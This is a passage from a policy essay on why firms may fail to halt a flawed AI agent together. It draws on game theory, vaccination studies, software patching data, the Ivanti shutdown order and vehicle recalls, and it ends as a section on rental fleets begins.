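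OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's pause are weak evidence of the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each company had just had incidents of its own and would have had reason to pause even if the other hadn't existed. Better evidence would be a company that slowed down because its rival had, or resumed because its rival hadn't slowed down.

### Promises to stop if others stop

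A company that fears stopping alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued in a post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to a summary by Fudan University, the post didn't propose that one laboratory go first because that laboratory would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to restrain its own work if rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and others could check that they had.

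The ten-deployer example shows why such promises can work. Suppose each firm can sign a binding promise to halt if all nine others halt. If any firm refuses, the promise has no effect and all ten keep running, so signing is safe and no firm can free-ride by staying out. If all ten sign, each avoids a loss of $3m a month.

The strict condition also gives every firm a veto, so a single firm that honestly doubts the danger can prevent the halt. If the firms require only nine signatures, the tenth can stay out and make $1.5m a month while each of the others loses $0.5m. The nine are still much better off than if all ten kept running their systems, but each would prefer to be the one outside. With replacement, the outsider would also gain the other firms' customers.

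Anthropic expressed an expectation rather than a binding commitment, and it didn't say which companies count as near the frontier. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, so a pause among American companies alone might not meet the condition for long. Companies can also change promises they make to themselves. OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Within two weeks, the company was rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023.

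The value of a conditional promise depends on how well it can be checked. To check a training pause, an inspector would need to know what a company's computers are doing and which training runs the pause covers. OpenAI's August pause permitted smaller-scale training, and Anthropic's covered only some environments, so an inspector who found a busy data centre would have learned very little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from coordination across the field, which it wants governments and industry to make verifiable.

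Halts of public products are much easier to check, because anyone can send a request to a rival's chatbot or model and see whether it replies. Rivals would discover a violation within hours, without the long delay that undermines restraint in training. Checking is harder when a company runs agents only for business customers or inside its own offices, or when it claims to have removed a dangerous function while leaving the rest of the service on. But for the ten firms with the flawed web-browsing agent, verification would probably be the easiest part of an agreement.

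### Antitrust limits on stopping together

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint halt appears to be such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety, because customers of all ten firms would lose the service at once. An essay in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law, both real and perceived, already discourages AI companies from working together on safety.

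On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the suit accuses the companies' leaders of forming an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegations are unproven, and the public statements the suit relies on didn't bind anyone to stop.

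Even a weak lawsuit can change a firm's decision. If each of the ten deployers expected joining the agreement to add more than $3m a month in legal costs, it would no longer be worth signing. A firm that halts alone for its own stated reasons faces less legal risk, so the law may favour separate halts even where a joint one would protect people better. OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay both came after the suit, and each company presented its decision as its own.

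An exemption would remove this obstacle, but companies could also use it as cover to raise prices or delay better products. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, distinguish a short halt over a specific, published flaw from an open-ended agreement to develop more slowly. The ten firms would have a good claim to protection for the first kind of agreement.

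### Whether restraint protects the leading companies

Sceptics suspect that companies call for restraint because it protects their position. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The argument has some force, because if every company stops at once, the leaders stay ahead and save the money they would have spent competing. New rules may also be harder for small companies to satisfy than for large ones.

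In reply, Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The pauses are also some evidence against the sceptics, since OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up time without a guarantee that the other would. But the sacrifices were small and partly self-protective, and a company could make them sincerely while also hoping for rules that hurt its competitors. Even if the firms' motives are self-interested, halting a dangerous system still prevents harm. If the ten firms' flaw is real, halting all ten agents saves $150m a month in expected losses.

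The details of a proposal are more informative than the motives behind it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that exercises restraint loses its advantage, because it waits while the follower catches up. Freezing every company in its current place would preserve that advantage. A pause that applied only at the frontier, and left smaller companies free to catch up, would be hard to explain as protection for the companies already there.

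## Evidence from vaccination

The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about whether companies would switch off products in use, but millions of people have faced a similar choice about vaccination. Getting vaccinated has drawbacks for the individual, and it makes infection less likely for everyone else. Researchers have modelled the temptation to rely on others to get vaccinated, tested for it in experiments and measured what overcomes it.

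### Herd protection and the vaccination game

The basic reproduction number, R, is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 5 and 60% of people are immune, each case still causes two more and the disease spreads. At 80% each case causes only one more, and above that level the disease dies out. The share that must be immune to stop the spread is 1 − 1/R. Above that share, people who can't have the vaccine, such as very young babies, are also safe. This effect is called herd protection or herd immunity.

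Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked whether self-interested people would reach that level on their own. In their game, the vaccine works perfectly but can have side effects. The ratio r is the expected harm from the vaccine divided by the harm from catching the disease. Tjikundi and Broom (2025) restate the game step by step in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*.

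Over time the disease settles at a level where each case causes exactly one more, which happens when 1/R of the population is still susceptible. If a share p of people vaccinate, all the susceptible people come from the remaining 1 − p. An unvaccinated person's chance of never catching the disease is then 1/(R(1 − p)), so the chance of catching it is

1 − 1/(R(1 − p)).

A self-interested person vaccinates only if this chance is greater than r. Coverage therefore stops rising when the two are equal, at

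p = 1 − 1/(R(1 − r)).

With R = 5 and r = 0.5, coverage stops at 60%, well short of the 80% that would end the spread. Other values of r give the following results for the same disease:

| Relative cost of vaccination (r) | Self-interested coverage | People per 100 who catch the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 47 |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 80 |

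At 60% coverage, people who skip the vaccine are no better off than those who take it, because their 50% chance of catching the disease is as bad as the vaccine. If coverage rose to 80%, the average harm per person would fall by a fifth.

In this model, each extra vaccination prevents one infection on average until the disease disappears. At 60% coverage, half of that benefit goes to the vaccinated person, who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of infection. The person's own share shrinks as coverage rises and reaches zero at 80%, the threshold at which the disease disappears, so even a slight drawback to vaccination keeps voluntary coverage below it. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* applies the same reasoning to a disease that kills about half of those who catch it. The drawbacks of vaccination are tiny by comparison, so self-interest alone brings coverage very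 close to the threshold.

Bauch and Earn conclude that a vaccine scare tends to reduce uptake more for diseases that spread more easily, such as measles. In the formula, this is true of a scare bad enough to stop everyone from vaccinating, because coverage for these diseases starts higher and falls to zero. A milder scare reduces coverage less for diseases that spread more easily. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 18 percentage points when R is 5 and by 6 when R is 15. Bauch and Earn also expect coverage to be hard to restore after a scare, even once people's fear of the vaccine has largely passed.

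The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Tjikundi and Broom replaced that assumption with real contact networks, including one of 86 people in a village in Malawi. In the village network, self-interested coverage was higher than with even mixing when r was below about 0.39, and lower above that.

### Free-riding in experiments

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students play 24 rounds of a game in groups of eight to ten. In each round, the players decided simultaneously whether to buy a flu vaccine for 20 or 60 points. An unvaccinated player who caught flu lost between 100 and 400 points, and the chance of catching it fell as more of the group vaccinated. The vaccine halved both the chance of infection and the loss from it. Players could earn up to $10, depending on how many points they had left.

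Players bought the vaccine 53% of the time. They were 19 percentage points less likely to buy it if everyone else in the group had done so in the previous round than if nobody had. The estimated probability of buying fell from 83% to 57% when the risk of infection was high, and from 42% to 29% when it was low.

So the players did free-ride, but much less than they would have out of pure self-interest. A player who expected all the others to vaccinate again had almost nothing to gain from the vaccine, yet in the high-risk rounds more than half of the players would still have bought it. Some may have expected others to skip it, and some may have wanted to protect the others. Players also became more likely to vaccinate each time they caught the flu, although an infection in one round did not affect the risk in the next.

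*On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy* (Betsch, Böhm and colleagues, 2017) asked 2,107 people in seven countries about two invented diseases, one with an R of 3 and the other with an R of 15. The vaccine had a 30% chance of side effects resembling the disease. Participants read that either 42% or 62% of the population had taken it. By Bauch and Earn's formula, a selfish person facing the disease with an R of 3 would vaccinate only if coverage were below 52%. That person would therefore vaccinate at 42% coverage, when the risk of infection is also about 42%, and refuse at 62%, when the risk is 12%.

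For that disease, average willingness to vaccinate fell from 60.3 on a 100-point scale at the lower coverage to 54.6 at the higher, far less than the complete reversal that selfish choice would produce. For the more contagious disease, vaccinating was in everyone's own interest at both levels, and coverage made no difference.

Betsch and colleagues found that explaining herd immunity raised willingness to vaccinate against the less contagious disease from 53.0 to 58.6, even though the explanation also tells people that they can rely on others. Nearly all of the gain came from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, where willingness rose from 45.0 to 56.6. In South Korea, Vietnam and Hong Kong it stayed at about 61. When coverage was high, an explanation stressing that others' vaccination protects the reader raised willingness by about one point, while one stressing that the reader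 could protect others raised it by nearly seven.

Lazić, Kalinova and colleagues (2021), in *Social nudges for vaccination*, repeated the main test with 543 people in the United Kingdom and again found a gain, though a small one. Telling people that 20% or 80% of the country had taken the vaccine had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against free-riding, because each of these groups had about 45 people, all of whom had just read about protecting others. A high figure can also have opposing effects, because it leads some people to think they can safely skip the vaccine and persuades others to do what most people do (Galizzi, Lau and colleagues, 2022, *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*).

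### How parents respond to outbreaks

If parents free-ride on herd protection, they should vaccinate more when that protection fails. In *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, Oster (2016) tested this with records of children starting kindergarten in several US states. Oster compared each county with itself over time to see whether more children had the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine in the year after a local outbreak.

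The largest outbreaks, which averaged about 150 cases, raised vaccination coverage by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the children who would otherwise have been unvaccinated. Even outbreaks of about five cases raised it by about 0.4 points. Coincidence probably doesn't explain these increases, because future outbreaks had no relation to current vaccination and uptake of other vaccines didn't change.

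However, the parents weren't responding to a real change in danger. An outbreak one year generally wasn't followed by more cases in the same county the next, apart from a modest carry-over after the largest outbreaks. Oster suggests that many parents treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case nearby. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), describes the behaviour as short-sighted and irrational. Parents who believe there is no risk still benefit from other people's vaccination, but they aren't knowingly taking advantage of it.

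*The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* also finds that pertussis outbreaks led more parents to vaccinate on time, at two months of age. The response came mainly from poorer families. Unlike in Oster's data, uptake of other vaccines also rose, perhaps because parents already at a clinic accepted the other vaccines that were due.

### Other reasons for refusing or delaying

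When people explain why they refuse a vaccine, they seldom mention relying on others to get vaccinated. Tjikundi and Broom cite an analysis of German social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines, which found six main reasons: little perceived benefit, little perceived risk of infection, health worries, lack of information, mistrust of institutions, and spiritual or religious beliefs. Free-riding could explain why some people cite a low risk of infection, but it doesn't explain the other reasons.

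Oster describes a trial in which parents who read a correction of the supposed link between vaccines and autism became less likely to believe in the link, but no more willing to vaccinate. Their mistrust of vaccines may have persisted, but a free-rider wouldn't have become more willing either, so the trial doesn't show which motive was at work. But counties where people searched more for "autism and vaccines" had lower vaccination coverage, which suggests that fear of the vaccine accounts for some of the refusals.

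Other people intend to vaccinate but don't get round to it. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, ran a trial in Sweden and checked participants' stated intentions against national vaccination records. Among participants offered no reward, 83.2% intended to get the vaccine within 30 days of becoming eligible, but only 71.6% did. Inconvenience and procrastination explain this gap better than free-riding does, since a free-rider would have no reason to plan to vaccinate.

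Some people also vaccinate mainly for the sake of others. In 2013 Israel asked parents to give their children an additional polio vaccine, largely to protect the wider population from a virus that was spreading without symptoms. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* draws on a telephone survey of 1,015 parents. The best-fitting model in the paper assumed that parents cared about others but that only some of them understood whom the campaign would protect.

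Actual coverage can exceed what the vaccination game predicts. Betsch and colleagues set R at 15 to resemble measles or pertussis. At that value the herd immunity threshold is 93%, and purely self-interested parents would stop vaccinating before coverage reached it. When Oster was writing, about 95% of American children had the pertussis vaccine. School rules, habit, doctors' advice and concern for other children probably explain part of the difference.

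### Payments, certificates and school rules

In the Swedish trial of 8,286 people, Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered some participants 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated within 30 days. Others received behavioural nudges, which raised their stated intentions but had no significant effect on whether they got vaccinated. Many governments instead required proof of vaccination, often a certificate, to enter places such as restaurants. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* collects estimates of how much these rules raised vaccination coverage.

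| Measure | Place | Change in uptake, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges | Sweden | No significant change |
| Payment of $24 | Sweden | +4.2 |
| Certificate | Germany | +4.7 to 6.2 |
| Certificate | Six Canadian provinces | +6.1 on average |
| Certificate | Italy | +9.7 to 12 |
| Certificate | France | +8 to 13 |

The figure for Canada leaves out four provinces where uptake did not rise significantly, so it overstates the average effect across the country. The certificate estimates are also less certain than the Swedish result, because governments didn't choose at random where to introduce the rules. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* notes that the researchers who made one set of European estimates warned against reading them as proof of cause and effect. Still, in France and Italy uptake began to rise about 20 days before the rules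 took effect, as one would expect if people were preparing for them.

The Swedish payment was small, but most of the money went to people who would have been vaccinated anyway. If about 76 of every 100 people collect $24 and only about four vaccinate because of it, each extra vaccination costs roughly $430. That may still be cheap in a pandemic. A follow-up, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, looked for side effects, including any effect on whether people took an unpaid second dose, and found no harm.

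Payments work better on undecided people than on those who have refused, according to *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, which found increases of 4.2% to 9% in COVID-19 vaccination. Their effect also varies by place. *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy*, a 2025 review of 19 articles, describes widely varying responses in the United States and a significant rise in Germany when incentives were combined with restrictions on unvaccinated people.

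Requiring vaccination for school has a mixed record. Oster notes that stricter school rules seem to raise coverage more than educating parents does, but may concentrate unvaccinated children in alternative schools, where outbreaks are more likely. *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* reports that coverage in Moldova remained uneven for a decade after the country introduced such a rule, and that parents could evade it with forged certificates. In Serbia, penalties for not vaccinating children had an immediate negative effect, which the review links to widespread distrust of the state.

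### How far the comparison with AI holds

People free-ride on vaccination less than the theory predicts, but deployers have much stronger reasons to free-ride. At the 60% coverage in the example, a vaccinated person receives half the benefit of their vaccination. A firm in the ten-deployer example receives one thirtieth of the benefit of its halt and remains exposed to the other nine firms' accidents. Israel's polio campaign is a closer parallel because most of the benefit went to other people. Even there, the parents gave up very little compared with a firm that loses $2m a month.

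With a perfect vaccine, self-interest still produces partial coverage, whereas in the ten-deployer example it produces no halts at all. (If the vaccine protects only partly, tipping becomes possible, as *The Vaccination Game* (2005) shows.)

A company that keeps its AI system running can also win customers from one that halts, while someone who skips a vaccine gains no customers from a neighbour who takes it. The medical experiments left out this kind of competition, so their results probably understate how much free-riding to expect among companies.

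Unlike a vaccination, which is usually over in minutes and can't be reversed, a halt costs the firm money every month, and the firm can end it at any time. Even a firm that halts out of concern for others has to keep making the same choice while its losses grow and its rivals carry on. A single reward like Sweden's wouldn't be enough. Each of the ten firms would need at least $1.5m for every month of the halt, and offering $1m would persuade none of them, since all ten have the same shortfall. Swedes differed in how close they were to vaccinating, so a small payment could persuade a few of them. Real deployers would differ too, so a modest payment might persuade those with the least to lose.

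Oster's findings probably carry over best to AI deployment. If deployers behave like the parents, they will halt after a well-known accident, even if the danger was just as great the month before, and will do little about a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anybody. Reporting small incidents promptly and publicly could then lead to more halts. In Oster's data, the first few cases had the largest effect per case, and vaccination rose more in states that managed outbreak responses centrally than in those that left them to each county.

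## Evidence from cybersecurity patching

When a software maker releases a patch, an update that repairs a security flaw, companies using the software face a choice much like whether to halt an AI system. Installing the patch often means taking the system down for a while, and sometimes breaks things that worked before. Until a company installs it, attackers may be able to take over the company's machine and use it against others, for example by breaking into a business partner's network. Patching therefore partly benefits others, as precaution does in the interdependent security model.

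Patching should be an easier decision than halting, because the system goes back into use afterwards. The ten firms have no patch for their agents and would lose $2m a month while they waited for one. If organisations are slow to patch, they will probably be slower to halt.

### A model of users who choose whether to patch

In *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, August and Tunca (2006) model people who decide whether to use a program and, if they do, whether to patch it. Those who value the program most also lose most in an attack. Patched users are safe. An unpatched user's risk grows with the number of other unpatched users, because worms (programs that copy themselves between machines) spread through unpatched machines.

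The users with the most at stake patch their software, and the rest take the risk. As in the vaccination game with a perfect vaccine, self-interest never leads everyone to take the precaution.

Suppose 100 people can use a free program, and its value to them is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Patching costs each user $16. An unpatched user's chance of being attacked equals the share of people who haven't patched, and an attack wipes out the program's whole value to that user. Forty people leave it unpatched, because someone who values the program at $40 then has a 40% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of $16, which equals the cost of patching. The last column below gives the program's total value to its users, minus patching costs and losses from attacks.

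| Policy | Patched | Unpatched | Stop using the program | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users decide | 60 | 40 | 0 | $3,720 |
| Patching is compulsory | 84 | 0 | 16 | $3,528 |
| Rebate of $5.33 for patching | 67 | 33 | 0 | $3,748 |

Compulsory patching does worst here. It drives away 16 people who value the program at less than $16, and makes others spend $16 to avoid a smaller loss. The rebate does slightly better than leaving users alone, because it persuades only those who were already close to patching. (It moves money between people, so it doesn't reduce the total.)

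August and Tunca find that for commercial software, a rebate for patching is best for both society and the seller when the security risk and the cost of patching are high. If either is low, it is best to let users decide whether to patch. For free software, a tax on use usually works better, because it discourages people who gain little from the software but put others at risk. According to Government Technology, they also concluded that requiring users to patch by contract does not work.

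This argument against compulsion is weaker when outsiders are at risk, because the model counts only losses to users. In the example, if each unpatched machine also did more than $4.80 of damage to outsiders, compulsory patching would be better than letting users decide. Each agent in the ten-deployer example does an expected $10m of harm to outsiders a month, five times its profit.

August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, suggest that software makers charge customers for the right to decide whether to patch, so that those who give up the right pay less. An AI developer could similarly offer a discount to deployers that let it switch off their agents in an emergency. Deployers might accept a fairly small discount before anyone had found a flaw, when a halt still seemed unlikely.

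### How quickly organisations patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which summarises the annual breach report of the telecoms company Verizon, 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The breach report covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025.

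Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with repair records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts every affected machine separately and finds that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The credit-rating company Moody's reports even longer times, with a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Its medians differ from Verizon's partly because Verizon counts from the day an organisation detects a flaw and Moody's from the day the flaw becomes public.

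Attackers are much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack: 63 days in 2018, minus one in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means the first attack comes, on average, before the patch is released. A few flaws that attackers knew about long in advance could pull this average down, but in those cases even instant patching would have been too late. An organisation could have protected itself only by disconnecting the product or restricting its use.

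### How AI has changed the interval in 2026

The average was already negative in 2025, so the AI models released in 2026 can't be the only cause, but they do make it much quicker to turn a published flaw into a working attack. In September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported on a tool that uses a patch to work out how to attack machines that haven't installed it.

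The security company CrowdStrike looked at flaws with published demonstration attack code. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 91% of these flaws within 48 hours, and the fastest within 35 minutes. Flaws without published code probably take longer to exploit.

One attack in August shows how little time defenders may have. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents used a cheap model with downloadable weights, so no developer could have cut off the attacker's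 access.

Attackers may not need a published flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before its patch was public, from only a rough idea of what it concerned. If a hint is enough for attackers, a firm that halts and publicly explains why could lead them to the nine agents still running. The firm would do better to tell the developer and the other deployers privately first, although a quiet halt does less to persuade the others that the danger is real.

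### What the Heartbleed experiment found

Some organisations leave a flaw open because they don't know they have it. Researchers measured how much this matters after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Attackers could use it to steal a website's secret keys. When the flaw became public on 7 April 2014, it affected 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Nearly all of the best-known sites patched within a day. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two months.

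Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers looked up email contacts for the operators of roughly 200,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided the 4,648 contacts into two groups and emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the operator's vulnerable machines and linked to instructions for repairing them. The researchers counted an operator as having reacted once it patched at least one machine.

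After a day, 20.6% of the operators in the first group had patched, compared with 10.8% of those who had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email had increased the share of operators who had patched by nearly half. Both groups eventually reached about 57%. About 200 of the first 2,300 emails did not arrive, so the effect might have been larger if they all had.

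Ignorance therefore explains some of the delay, but six in ten of the operators in the first group had still done nothing after eight days. All 17 operators who answered a survey said they had heard of Heartbleed and had taken some action before the email came. They usually explained that they didn't control the remaining unpatched servers or that their own scans had missed them.

AI deployers could easily have the same problem. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 45% of employees use unapproved AI tools, three times the share a year earlier. A company can't halt an agent it doesn't know its staff are running. A developer would probably achieve more by sending each customer a list of that customer's flawed agents than by only publishing a general warning.

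### Deadlines for federal agencies

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems, but its directives don't bind private companies. Its earlier directives gave agencies 15 days to fix the most critical flaws and 30 days to fix another urgent group, according to *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026). SecurityWeek notes that agencies had to report their progress on flaws in the catalogue but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

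On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a stricter directive, partly because AI may leave defenders less time to react. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* explains that agencies must now consider whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If attackers are using the flaw against exposed systems, the agency has three days to patch it when they can automate the attack, and up to two weeks when they can neither automate it nor gain full control. At one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update.

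The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, which is the situation the ten firms face.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so it is too early to know whether they can keep to it. CISA's three-day deadline is less than a tenth of Verizon's 43-day median, but it doesn't measure how fast agencies work. The medians from Verizon and Moody's don't separate federal agencies from companies, so they can't be used to tell whether orders work better than voluntary action. Moody's figures do suggest that proof of danger has a limited effect, since organisations fixed flaws already under attack only 20 days sooner than other flaws.

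### The order to disconnect Ivanti products

In early 2024 CISA went further and ordered agencies to switch off two Ivanti products, Connect Secure and Policy Secure. Connect Secure lets employees reach their organisation's internal network from outside, and Policy Secure controls access to that network. An attacker who breaks into either one can gain a route to many other systems.

According to ThreatDown, Ivanti first warned about the flaws on 10 January 2024. CISA issued an emergency directive on 19 January, but some attackers found ways around the temporary protections. They stole login details, moved deeper into networks and hid evidence of their activity, which made Ivanti's checking tool less reliable.

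On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to disconnect every copy of both Ivanti products by 11:59pm on Friday 2 February. According to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024), the order followed the discovery of two more flaws, and officials had identified about 15 agencies that used the products.

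The order also set the conditions for switching the products back on. Agencies had to restore each device to its factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and replace any certificates, keys and passwords that attackers might have seen. They had to report their progress by 5 February. They also had to assume that attackers had taken over connected user accounts, and to reset many of those accounts' passwords twice by 1 March.

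Ivanti had released patches on 31 January and 1 February, so an agency that worked quickly could have had its devices back in service within days. But on 8 February the company reported another flaw and issued new patches to replace the earlier ones. FedRAMP (2024), the federal programme that approves cloud services, passed on CISA's instruction to install them, so an agency that had rebuilt its devices immediately had to update them again about a week later.

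The Ivanti order shows that a government can demand a halt within about two days and tie the restart to specific repairs instead of a fixed date. It doesn't show that agencies would have done too little without it, since intruders threatened the agencies' own networks and some agencies might have disconnected anyway. No rivals could take customers from an agency that disconnected. The order didn't cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or any private company that used the same products.

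### Whether free-riding explains the delay

An organisation that delays patching is often the first to be harmed by the delay. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Since organisations have this much reason to patch for their own sake, free-riding is unlikely to account for most of the delays in patching.

A shortage of staff explains the recent slowdown better than free-riding does. Abbasi reports that the number of cases linked to CISA's catalogue, counting each affected machine, rose by 78% in a year to 527 million. Organisations closed 65% of them within 28 days, down from 73%, but the number they closed rose by almost 60%. Free-riders probably wouldn't have increased their effort that much. Qualys sells tools that automate repairs, so it has an interest in showing that human staff can't keep up. But the Center for Internet Security's *Security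 Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Federal agencies, which don't compete for customers, also fall behind, partly because they lack money.

Companies still choose how many security staff to hire. A company that bears only part of the damage from its break-ins has reason to hire too few, and its staff will then truthfully report that they have no time. Free-riding could therefore reduce staffing budgets without showing up in any of these figures.

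Old equipment causes delays that better incentives can't quickly fix. Embedded devices (computers built into other products) made up 56% of the machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed when the researchers prepared their emails. They didn't contact the operators of these devices, because many probably had no way to patch them. The AI equivalent is a deployer running its own copy of a model that the developer no longer supports. Neither a warning nor a rebate for repairs will help this deployer, which has to replace the model or switch it off.

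Organisations may also delay because they fear an outage. Many install updates only at scheduled times and after approval, and Abbasi treats these steps as part of a limit on how fast people can patch. A deployer would have less to fear if it had rehearsed a shutdown and kept a simpler service in reserve, or if it could disable web browsing without stopping the whole agent.

The clearest sign of free-riding is what websites did after patching Heartbleed. If an attacker had already copied a site's secret key, the site needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that proves its identity to visitors, as well as the patch. Operators patched about 73% of vulnerable servers within a month, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates. Free-riding would produce this pattern, because much of the benefit of a new certificate goes to visitors. But 14% of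 the sites that replaced their certificates kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Those sites probably misunderstood the danger, since they did the extra work without getting the protection.

Free-riding is likely to matter more when the ten firms decide whether to halt than it does in patching. A security team may have thousands of flaws to repair, but a firm that knows where its agent runs can switch it off with one decision, so a lack of staff is a poor excuse. A halt would also cost the firm far more than most patches do, and the firm would keep much less of the benefit. Extra staff and better warnings would help these firms repair their agents, but wouldn't give the firms a reason to switch the agents off in the meantime.

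## Evidence from product recalls and grounded fleets

Transport companies regularly learn that a car or aircraft they earn money from may be dangerous. A manufacturer that finds such a defect issues a recall, which asks owners to return the product for repair, replacement or refund. A private owner can often comply by spending an afternoon at a dealer's workshop. A company that rents out cars or flies cargo has to stop using a vehicle that earns it money, sometimes before anyone has found a repair, while its rivals may carry on. Its decision is much closer than the private owner's to the one facing the ten firms.

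### Private owners

Many owners ignore recalls even when the repair is free. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported in 2021 that 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired, according to the Government Accountability Office. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) cites a newer, higher estimate from the company Recall Masters, that completion rates eventually level off between 75% and 87%. Recalls covered more than 28 million vehicles in 2025, so even an 87% completion rate would leave at least 3.6 million unrepaired.

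Older cars are much less likely to get recall repairs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, gives an average completion rate of 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those five to ten years old. NHTSA warns against comparing one recall with another, because parts shortages delay some repairs.

Rates for consumer products vary even more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives a correction rate of 65% for 865 cases from 2014 to 2016, but this includes corrections by manufacturers and shops as well as by consumers. For its *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024), the campaign group Kids in Danger asked for records on 96 children's products recalled in 2022 and received usable data on only 34. Owners and sellers had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the items, WSB-TV reported. The group concluded that the other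 78% were still in homes and nurseries. That is probably too pessimistic because, as the GAO points out, people may throw a cheap product away, and the correction rate doesn't count that.

In 32 recalls that the CPSC studied, only about a quarter of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company. Some consumers keep using a recalled product, perhaps more carefully, because they judge the risk to be low. It is less clear why some owners leave recalled cars unrepaired. The GAO advised NHTSA to regularly research what influences recall repairs, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

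Free-riding explains little of owners' failure to get recalled cars repaired, since a repair mainly protects the people inside the car. The figures are still a reason for concern about AI models that deployers download and run themselves. If those deployers responded to a free fix as car owners respond to recalls, about three in ten would still be running the flawed version years later.

### Rental companies and recalled cars

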